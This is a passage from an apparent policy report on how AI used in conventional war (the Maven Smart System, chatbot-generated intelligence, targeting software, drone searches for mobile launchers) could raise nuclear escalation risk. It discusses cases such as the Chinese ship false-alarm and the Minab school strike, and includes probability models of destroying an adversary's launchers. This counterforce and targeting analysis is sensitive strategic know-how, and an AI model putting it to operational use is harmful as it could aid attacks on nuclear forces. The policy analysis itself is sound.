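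The Maven Smart System is the software most likely to supply that data. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to label drone images. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main industrial partner (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Maven now combines intelligence from many sources on a digital map and suggests targets to commanders. In a March 2026 letter, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told military leaders that Maven would become a programme of record by the end of September, which secures its long-term use (Reuters, carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026). NATO has used its own version since 2025 (Heise, *Palantir*).

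It is not publicly known whether US Strategic Command uses Maven. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the military uses it "in every combatant command, or regional theater". Strategic Command is a combatant command, but its mission is worldwide rather than regional, so it is unclear whether this description includes it. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, was speaking about AI in general when he told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and keep it subordinate to people. It would be surprising if the command had no access to such a widely used system, but access to a map is very different from a connection to launch procedures, and there is no public sign of such a connection.

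Maven's output could reach nuclear officers anyway. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who ran the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the military, announced that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. A report on Russian troop movements is useful to officers monitoring the nuclear situation, whatever its source. Shanahan worries that the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them. The 2022 American pledge would help only if someone noticed that a machine had produced the report.

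Much less is known about China and Russia. A 2020 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, quoted in the *Doomsday Machine* article, describes a Chinese effort to build "seamless links" between conventional and nuclear operations. That suggests an aim similar to CJADC2's, or a more ambitious one, but it doesn't show what China has built or how much AI it uses. Russia has shared radars, but it is unknown whether it has anything like Maven connected to its nuclear headquarters.

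### Why a picture of a launcher does not show the warhead

A dual-capable weapon can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. SIPRI gives Russia's Iskander system, which fires short-range ballistic and cruise missiles, as one example. China's DF-26, in service since 2016, has a much longer range, and Chinese writers advertise that its crews can "change the warhead, not the missile". Every American aircraft with a nuclear role also has a conventional one.

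*Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) examines what happens when one side misjudges, before launch, whether the other's missiles carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Acton considers this more dangerous than confusion about a missile already in flight. A launcher can stay in view for days or weeks, which gives the other side time to respond, and most of its possible responses are less extreme than a nuclear launch and therefore more likely.

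Image-recognition software can learn to tell nuclear launchers from conventional ones if they look different. China's DF-21 missile has both nuclear and conventional variants, and satellite pictures show clear differences between the nuclear DF-21A and the conventional DF-21C and D. A program trained on enough good pictures should be able to distinguish them, at least until China starts using camouflage or decoys.

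The DF-26 is harder to classify because the same missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The warhead is small and sits inside the missile, and crews can load it from a bunker without being seen by satellite. Sharper images and better models won't solve this, because the images don't show which warhead is fitted. A program may correctly identify a DF-26 with 99 per cent confidence without detecting whether it is nuclear-armed.

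Analysts can look for indirect signs of nuclear warheads, such as special transport vehicles, trained crews or guarded storage sites. In Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, Russia has dual-capable missiles and aircraft and a renovated bunker complex behind triple fencing. Russia could therefore keep nuclear warheads there, but analysts can't tell from these signs whether it does, because it may only want to be able to bring them in quickly.

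According to Acton, the most reliable way to tell which warhead a launcher carries is to follow it continuously from the moment its crew loads the warhead. AI could make this easier, but even a small chance of losing a launcher each hour adds up. To take an invented figure, a program with a 99 per cent chance of keeping track of each launcher in any given hour would lose just over half of them within three days. Even if it found a launcher again, there would be no way to be sure which warhead it was now carrying.

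Human analysts have mistaken nuclear missiles for conventional ones. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent conventional and nuclear coastal cruise missiles with almost identical airframes to Cuba. American analysts correctly identified conventional missiles at four sites, but assumed that the nuclear missiles, which were still in crates, were also conventional. As a result, American planners preparing to invade Cuba did not account for about 80 nuclear warheads. A recognition program trained on those analysts' labels would have learned their mistake and applied it to every new photograph.

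Leaders tend to make the opposite error. During the same crisis, President Kennedy's advisers assumed, with little direct evidence, that Soviet bombers and fighters in Cuba had nuclear weapons available. This was partly prudent, since mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one is worse than the reverse. But it means a weapon that a program labels "unknown" may be described to a president as nuclear, and may be recorded as conventional on a target list that has no category for uncertain cases.

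An adversary can also mistake a weapon's role when no ambiguity is intended. The American B-1B bomber lost its nuclear role in 1994, and engineers later modified it so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. North Korea still called a 2017 B-1B exercise near the Korean peninsula a "nuclear bomb dropping drill". North Korea may have believed this, or the claim may have been propaganda.

The problem varies by country. In 2020 China still appeared to keep nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades. Acton estimated that nuclear and conventional variants of the same missile might mix in the field if their bases were less than 400 kilometres apart, and found only one pair of brigades that might meet that condition. The DF-26 and Chinese plans to move conventional missiles between regions in a war could both weaken this separation. Russia appears to group few of its dual-capable missiles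 and aircraft by nuclear or conventional role.

### From sensor to order: an air-defence network

The Arms Control Association describes how planning software could make such mistakes worse. Military staffs normally check a plan for its effect on the enemy's nuclear forces. Software with bad code or incomplete data might give that effect too little weight and propose a strike on a nuclear command site that nobody intended to attack. If the weapon carrying out the plan is also partly autonomous, each stage may depend on the other for that check.

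Suppose NATO and Russia are fighting in the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and needs to fly in more. Acton thinks the United States would therefore probably strike command and warning sites deep inside Russia to gain time. An American headquarters decides to disable one region's air defences for three days.

Satellites, aircraft and listening posts collect radar and radio signals, and recognition software uses them to identify 200 sites. One is a relay station that passes radar data to missile batteries. It also carries one of the lines to a regiment of mobile nuclear missiles, over a buried cable that gives off no signal the sensors can detect. The database lists the site as an "air-defence relay", which is accurate but omits the most important fact about it, its link to the nuclear regiment.

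A planning program then looks for the smallest group of sites whose loss would break up the network, and proposes 40. If it chose at random, the relay would have a one-in-five chance of being included. But the program tends to select sites with many connections, and engineers often run new lines through stations that already have many. Sites with a hidden second role may therefore be more likely than others to be selected.

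A targeting officer compares the 40 sites with a list of places that need special permission. The relay isn't on it, because no one on the American side knows about the cable. A lawyer confirms that the relay is a military target, a general signs the order, and a missile destroys it. People are involved at every stage, but they have no information beyond what the program had.

Commanders in Moscow see that the missile regiment has lost one of its communications lines and switched to a backup, and that several other sites went silent within the same hour. They send the mobile missiles out of their garrisons to protect them. American satellites detect the movement, conventional intelligence software flags it, and the report goes to both nuclear officers and the regional headquarters. The recipients see Russia dispersing nuclear missiles, and nothing in the report connects this to a relay station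 that the database had listed as air defence.

Without AI, a staff working from the same database would have taken longer, and an analyst might have had time to wonder why an air-defence relay needed so many lines. Staff with 40 targets to approve in an afternoon are less likely to ask.

Software could also have prevented the strike. A program can compare every target with every available record, which a tired officer won't do, and could flag any site with unexplained connections. This would work only if commanders wanted such a check and accepted the delay. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) includes planning and decision support among the uses of AI that could raise or lower nuclear risk depending on the details. The American firm Rhombus Power says that during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan it helped India recognise that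 activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. This is the company's own account, but the use it describes is plausible.

### How separate the launch order is

In the Baltic example, software plays no part in the American launch order, and an error in Maven can't supply the president's codes or authenticate an order. The Russian team in the Carnegie Endowment (2017) volume describes the command systems of strategic nuclear forces as "isolated and highly protected" and probably safe from cyberattack, though it concedes that secrecy prevents it from being very specific. It is more worried about the radio links to early-warning satellites, which an attacker might disable or use to create a false alarm.

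Scharre and Depp reported in June 2026 that nuclear AI was a low priority at the Pentagon, which is another reason not to be alarmed. The continuing work they give as an example, protecting NC3 from cyberattack, should make the system safer. Chinese contributors to the 2017 volume thought the risks of entanglement were real and growing, but somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believed, because of China's own policy choices. They made that judgement before China moved towards launch on warning, a change that makes the loss of a warning sensor more urgent.

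This evidence is good on the launch order itself but weaker on everything that happens before it. If the Pentagon is putting its effort into conventional planning and intelligence, AI is spreading fastest in the parts of the system where nuclear and conventional work already overlap.

| Layer | Separate from conventional operations today? |
|---|---|
| Authority to launch, and authentication of the order | Yes in the United States; probably in Russia and China, with little public detail |
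| Links that carry the order | Partly; some satellites that serve submarines and bombers are plausible targets in a conventional war |
| American warning networks | Partly; separate networks and standards, but a shared control station |
| Warning sensors | No in the United States and Russia; probably not in China |
| Intelligence on foreign forces | No; the same reports are useful to conventional and nuclear commanders |
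| Joint command software | Unclear; CJADC2 includes a link to NC3, and Maven's use at Strategic Command is unconfirmed |
| Bases and staff | Mixed; some Chinese bases oversee both kinds of missile brigade |
| Missiles and aircraft | Often not; American nuclear aircraft, the Iskander and the DF-26 all have both roles |

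## How AI in a conventional war shapes what leaders believe and how long they have

A president who has to decide about nuclear weapons during a conventional war will have been reading reports on that war for days or weeks. Software now helps produce many of those reports and speeds up the fighting they describe. Even if there is no AI in the launch procedure, an error in the reports can convince a leader that the enemy is doing something it isn't, and a faster war leaves less time to notice the mistake.

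### How an error reaches the top

A decision-support system is software that describes a situation, predicts what will happen next or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to a person. SIPRI treats description, prediction and recommendation as separate functions, and an error in each reaches the person with launch authority in a different way.

Descriptive software sorts and labels what sensors and analysts have collected, and the people who use its output treat its mistakes as facts. Suppose a program labels a convoy of fuel trucks as missile launchers. The regional headquarters puts launchers on its map, Pentagon officials tell the president that missiles are moving, and nobody at the briefing has seen the original picture. Each office shortens the report before passing it on, and can easily leave out that the program was 70 per cent confident in its label.

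Predictive software is reliable when physics largely determines the outcome. It can calculate where a ballistic missile will land, and engineers can check the method against test flights. SIPRI doubts that it can reliably predict intentions or national resolve, which leaders care about most in a nuclear crisis. A wrong prediction of this kind is also hard to detect, because leaders act on it. If software forecasts an attack and the president disperses the bombers, the enemy may raise its own alert in response, which will make the forecast seem right.

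When an AI program recommends military responses, it narrows the options before the leader sees them. A general who presents three responses to the sinking of a ship may not know which others the program discarded, or why. SIPRI warns that even without a recommendation, the layout and phrasing of a program's output can lead a reader towards an escalatory conclusion.

Errors in describing a situation probably matter most, because predictions and recommendations depend on the description. Even a program that reasons perfectly will give bad advice if it starts from a false report. The best-documented case so far began with a false description of a ship's cargo.

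### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN published an exclusive by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retell CNN's account in this order:

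1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into an AI chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
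4. The military planned an interception. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The most dramatic details have less support, since The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the boarding party to two of the four and the aircraft to the other two. One source called the report "entirely false" and thought that it "almost started a war", though the second claim is a guess about what China would have done.

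The accounts differ on how the error was found. Ynet and Schuler credit officials who took a second look. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst, which may be a garbled reference to the person who wrote the report. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, considers the question open. The safeguards worked, although very late, if the rules required someone to check the raw intelligence before any boarding, but the United States was lucky if one officer just happened to be suspicious.

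CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. No official account appears to have followed.

Humans were in the loop throughout. The analyst chose to consult the chatbot and circulate the result, officers planned the interception, and commanders sent the aircraft. The operation would have satisfied every version of the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described. People also stopped the operation, so the case is partly evidence for human control.

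American intelligence has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States alleged that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The two governments argued for weeks before inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The 2026 error came during a war, when armed forces were already nearby and a single analyst with a chatbot could produce a finished report. Even so, an armed boarding would have been far from a nuclear crisis. China might have protested or sent warships, and both governments would have had chances to back down. The 2026 incident suggests that a false belief can easily reach people with weapons, but it is weaker evidence that the two countries came close to war.

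### Why people accept the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, or to overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After a first judgement, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they made the adviser sound, and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

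People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off only among those who knew most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also affected the answers.

The participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and trained officers may do better. But officers also work under time pressure, and many are new to these tools. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy, quoted in the Jerusalem Post, would give about three million soldiers and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a rollout on that scale would move many people from distrusting AI to trusting it too much.

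Keating calls the ship incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst better than the commanders, who seem not to have known that a chatbot was involved. They trusted a document in a familiar format from an office whose reports they were used to believing. Training officers to question AI output will not help much if they can't tell which reports contain it. According to Schuler, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

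Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

People can also defer to a machine when they know what it is. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas. Early in the war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices, despite evidence that as many as 10 per cent were wrong.

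Bias doesn't explain all of this, because a reviewer who is willing to doubt the program may still lack the time or independent information to check it. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that a leader whose information all comes from one automated chain has no other basis for judging its recommendation.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Maven Smart System supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes counted in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). American officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

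The Decoder describes roughly 1,000 targets that the software suggested on the first day, not targets struck, so the count is uncertain. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a pause would have about 86 seconds for each. Nobody worked that way, but the figure gives a sense of scale. Fifty reviewers sharing the list over the same period would have had 72 minutes per target, and Israel may have been responsible for checking some of the targets.

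Much of the vetting also came earlier. Officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, although they reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. Early vetting reduces the pressure on the first day, but it is risky because a building's use can change after someone has approved it as a target. The time left for a final check therefore matters most. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", though no figure for it is public.

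Software shortens the time between receiving information and acting on it, an effect called time compression. Maven reduces hours or days of planning to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The time saved could go into more careful review, but in Iran at least some of it went into more strikes. O'Connor reports that by July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command was telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted".

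A president who oversees a campaign at this pace sees totals and a few highlights. If one target in 500 has some hidden connection to the enemy's nuclear forces, a campaign of 20 strikes a day would hit such a target about once every 25 days, and the staff might notice the enemy's reaction before the next one. A campaign of 1,000 strikes a day would hit about two on the first day. The error rate is the same at both paces, but at the faster one the enemy's leaders lose two nuclear-related sites within hours and have good reason to see a pattern. The war with Iran couldn't test this because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

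### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 182, according to Egypt Independent.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. American databases still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes there and written a note, but the people choosing targets missed it, partly because their systems were not connected, The Decoder reports. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency",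 had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some of those warnings were alerts in the targeting software.

AI's role is less certain. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and pointed out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that an internal Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several causes, along with outdated images and staff cuts. These accounts can all be true. Maven may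 have passed on an old label that some people had failed to correct and others were too rushed to question. The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by 26 November. The administration had not directly accepted blame when the Associated Press (2026) reviewed the case in July, although Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

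Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has added more open-source information and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so an old label stays in them until a person changes it.

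Minab was a catastrophe for civilians and had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but the mistake resembles the one in the Baltic example, where a database listed a relay station as air defence and omitted its link to a missile regiment. The changes to Maven would only partly help with such a target, because a check for civilian use would not flag the relay, though a check for old or inconsistent records might.

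### Who can afford to lose three minutes

When an alarm comes, AI in a conventional war can leave leaders less time to decide, even though it does not make nuclear missiles fly faster. It can add to the events they have to interpret and add false or conflicting reports about those events.

Suppose an American president has ten minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent nuclear attack, and spends three of them checking whether a report from the conventional war is true. That leaves seven minutes, and the option to launch the silo-based missiles on warning expires if the president waits too long. An adviser who asks for five more minutes may therefore be asking the president to give up that option.

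The same three minutes make very little difference to a state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as India probably does with most of its arsenal. Crews would have to bring the weapons together before anyone could launch them, and leaders would probably discover a false alarm in that time. SIPRI concludes that this arrangement reduces the risk of escalation from errors in decision-support software. It also puts France in the safer group because France has no launch-on-warning posture, although it keeps some warheads ready to fire. The pressure to decide within minutes comes more from the fear of losing weapons by waiting than from having them ready.

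In June 2025 SIPRI still counted China among the states that typically store their warheads separately from their launchers in peacetime. As China deploys more warheads and develops launch on warning, losing minutes to decide will start to matter in Beijing as it does in Washington and Moscow.

Storing warheads apart from missiles carries its own risk in a fast conventional war. A state that needs a day or two to assemble its weapons can ignore the loss of three minutes, but not a campaign that might destroy its storage sites, roads and launchers within a day. Software that lets an enemy strike 1,000 targets on the first day is therefore more worrying for such a state than software that delays a briefing. The state's leaders may decide to bring warheads and missiles together early, while the war is still conventional, and the enemy's satellites may see them doing it.

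### The case that AI helps leaders

Many people who want more AI in military decisions accept that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. One of them is Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he argues that planners in a war with China would need to know how far they could go without provoking a nuclear response, and that AI could help them find out. A model could combine profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed aims, each side's forces and what each side has at stake.

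Peters illustrates this with an invented example in which the United States strikes a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance that China responds with large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance that it does nothing, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Guam and a 2 per cent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the result as one input among several. Peters knows that AI models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated crises, but he thinks it would be irresponsible not to use a forecasting model like this if it predicted better than people do.

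A staff that thinks of Hainan as just another naval base might never discuss a nuclear response, and a figure of 12 per cent would force it to. But the number may also seem more reliable than it is, and a general who hears it may not ask how the programmers estimated what Hainan is worth to Xi.

Lin offers a more cautious defence. AI might resolve conflicting signals faster during a nuclear alarm, or it might produce more false indications of attack, and Lin thinks the balance depends on the use and on the country's forces. A country with no silo-based missiles, for example, would have less need to launch on warning and so less to fear from a false indication. Lin considers an application less risky the more of these conditions it meets:

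- Mistakes would have small consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Someone can compare the output with a known truth.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Something else can limit the damage if it fails.

The chatbot in the ship case met some of these conditions. Businesses use chatbots to summarise documents, and there seems to have been time for a review, although nobody did one until the aircraft were in the air. But the consequences of a mistake were large, and the only sure way to learn what the ship was carrying was to open its containers. Peters's model would meet fewer of the conditions. Lin regards judging intent as inherently risky for AI, and thinks AI is better suited to problems with a measurable answer than to recommending courses of action.

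Lin also uses a false alarm from November 1979 to show what such a system could miss. Someone had loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the displays showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic tape would contain exactly the data a real attack would produce. An AI that received only the tape's data would have made that mistake, but one with its own connection to the radar sites might have detected that they were tracking nothing.

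AI could catch errors elsewhere too. A second program could have checked the Chinese ship's supposed cargo against port records and earlier voyages before the report went out. Without different data, and preferably a different model, it might repeat the first program's mistake. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm, and so don't get them. They presumably ask even less often for features that would warn of a nuclear connection.

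AI can also give leaders more time to decide, a benefit critics sometimes underestimate. If software cuts the work of comparing satellite and radar data from four minutes to one, a president with ten minutes to decide could have 13. The people who run the system determine whether the president gets those three minutes, because they could instead use them to check the warning again or move the decision deadline forward. Commanders in a conventional war have an obvious reason to use the saved time to act sooner. In March 2026, Cooper praised AI for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". But a president facing a possible nuclear attack usually gains more from deciding later than from deciding faster.

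### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The ship incident and Minab show that AI-assisted intelligence can go badly wrong even with people in charge, but not that it goes wrong more often than intelligence without AI. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes*, with little or no AI on board, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. AI's successes, such as stopping a false report, are also less likely to become public than its failures.

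A fair test would give matched teams of analysts the same intelligence, with errors planted in some of it, and let only some of the teams use AI. The military could then measure how many errors each team caught, how many it added and how confident it was when wrong. Some tests should impose wartime deadlines, because a team that catches mistakes in an afternoon may miss them in ten minutes.

Records from real operations would show how militaries used the time they saved. The optimists would have a strong case if reviewers in Iran spent longer on each target after Maven arrived, but not if the time per target fell as the number of strikes rose. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards, because a military then can't tell whether its tools help.

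*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase, so the finding does not prove that AI caused it, but it is evidence against the claim that better software reliably means fewer mistakes.

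Peters's proposal is the hardest to test. One model might put the chance of a nuclear response to a strike like the one on Hainan at 12 per cent, and another at 3 per cent. If the United States carried out ten such strikes, the chance that China would never respond with a nuclear weapon would be 28 per cent under the first model and 74 per cent under the second. That outcome would favour the second model, but not by enough to rule out the first. No government will run that experiment, and there are nowhere near ten comparable cases in history. Researchers can check such models on smaller questions, such as whether China will announce an exercise or recall an ambassador, but a good record on those would be little evidence that a model can predict when Chinese leaders would use a nuclear weapon.

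## Conventional AI that can find or strike nuclear forces

A mobile nuclear missile is hard to destroy mainly because the enemy doesn't know where it is. Software that helps a conventional army find such missiles can therefore weaken a nuclear deterrent, even if AI plays no part in ordering a nuclear launch. Strikes on an adversary's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons and their command, are called counterforce. A country can carry out such strikes without nuclear weapons of its own, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when its drones destroyed part of Russia's nuclear-capable bomber fleet.

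### From better searching to early use

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes drones that could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and algorithms that could combine the drones' images with other intelligence fast enough to follow a launcher almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing missile submarines. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, set out to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can.

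The Arms Control Association expects mobile launchers to lose their protection before submarines do, because some sensors for searching the ocean are still immature. Bombers are easier to find than either, since they usually stand on open airfields where satellites can see them. An attacker could also target command posts, which are far fewer than missiles, to cut off the launch order without having to find every launcher.

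Imagine a country with 20 mobile launchers, at war with a stronger neighbour whose drones have begun to appear over the forests where the launchers hide. Its leaders can protect their second-strike capability in several ways, all of them risky:

- They can scatter the launchers. This puts them on the roads, where they are easier to see, and the neighbour observes a nuclear force leaving its bases.
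- They can raise the alert level by fitting warheads and preparing missiles for launch, which leaves less time to discover a mistake.
- They can let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. More people are then able to start a nuclear war.
- They can use some of the weapons early, before the neighbour destroys them.

Horowitz thinks a fast conventional war could push states towards delegation and launch on warning, because leaders may fear losing before they have time to decide carefully. SIPRI adds that better searching may embolden the other side to attack nuclear forces it would otherwise have left alone. The drones in this example may only be searching, but similar drones could carry weapons, and the Arms Control Association warns that a government might mistake one kind for the other.

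### The chance of losing every launcher

In a simple model, an attacker finds and destroys each of a state's N launchers with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the state loses all of them is p^N, which falls exponentially as N grows if p is below 1.

| p for each launcher | Chance of losing all 20 | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% |
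| 0.99 | 82% | 37% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly triples the risk that a country with 20 launchers loses all of them. The attacker still has reason to hold back, since there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one launcher survives, and one missile can destroy a city. Better software can therefore frighten the defender well before it makes the attacker confident enough to strike.

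The formula assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely if one algorithm guides all of them. Suppose the algorithm works either well against the enemy's camouflage, with p at 0.99 for every launcher, or badly, with p at 0.81, and both cases are equally likely. The average is still 0.90, but the chance of losing all 20 launchers rises from 12 to 42 per cent, and the chance of losing all 100 rises from 0.003 to 18 per cent. Having more launchers therefore gives much less protection, because whatever helps the algorithm find one launcher also helps it find the rest.

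Failures would spread in the same way, because one good type of decoy could fool every drone at once. When the program performs badly, about 19 of the 100 launchers survive, and the attacker may not know beforehand how well it will perform. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, doubt that image recognition can threaten today's deterrents at all, citing bad data and the difficulty of compensating for it.

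In a crisis, leaders act on their estimate of p. Militaries keep their real success rates secret, so the other side has to guess from exercises, boasts and how drones perform in other countries' wars. If p is really 0.5, the chance of losing all 20 launchers is about one in a million, but a defender who believes p is 0.95 will behave as if the chance were more than one in three. The same overestimate is worse when the attacker makes it, because the attacker may then strike and leave about ten launchers able to retaliate.

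Such mistakes are most likely while a technology is new. Horowitz describes early "hype periods", when people expect more of a technology than it can do, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they believe. AI for finding nuclear forces may well be in a hype period now. If so, it would be less useful to an attacker than people expect, but it would still alarm a defender just as much. According to the Arms Control Association, a convincing demonstration of such AI in an exercise or a regional war could lead a nuclear state to put more warheads on missiles that it can launch on warning.

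### Why large arsenals are safer

*The End of MAD* (Glaser 2025) introduces a set of studies on whether new technology will let major powers destroy each other's ability to retaliate. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. The studies cover mobile missiles, submarines, command systems and missile defence. Together, they suggest that American prospects of limiting the damage from a nuclear war are "poor and declining". One reason is that a few dozen or a few hundred surviving weapons could do catastrophic damage, so an attacker has to destroy nearly all of a large arsenal to gain much.

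In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technological advances are making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons.

Glaser has the better case on Russia. *Current status*, a count of Russian nuclear forces, lists 198 mobile launchers for long-range missiles. If p were 0.95, about ten would survive on average. The attacker would also have to deal with the missiles in silos and on 13 submarines. This variety removes much of the worry about a single algorithm, because a program that recognises trucks in a forest would not help find a submarine. An attacker would need several technologies all to work at the same time.

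SIPRI also expects the most advanced nuclear states to keep key parts of their second-strike capability in the near term, but it is more worried about India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have smaller and less varied forces. China is somewhere in between. SIPRI thinks fear of advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. That response makes sense numerically, because adding launchers protects a small arsenal much more than it protects a large one.

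Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their own nuclear forces when they are confident they can retaliate. If so, the states with the most vulnerable arsenals will be the most tempted to automate warning or delegate launch authority. North Korea's law on automatic strikes fits this pattern, though fear for its leaders' lives may explain the law just as well.

### Operation Spider's Web

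On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service remotely opened the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks near several Russian air bases, and small drones flew out. Ukraine said it used 117 of them. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) concludes from video and satellite images that the drones destroyed 12 aircraft: seven Tu-95MS long-range bombers, four Tu-22M3 medium-range bombers and a transport plane. They also damaged two other aircraft and possibly eight more. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) reports that Ukraine had claimed 41 targets, while American officials thought the drones had destroyed about ten aircraft.

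The destroyed aircraft were at two bases, one in the Arctic and one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Each drone cost between $600 and $1,000, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*.

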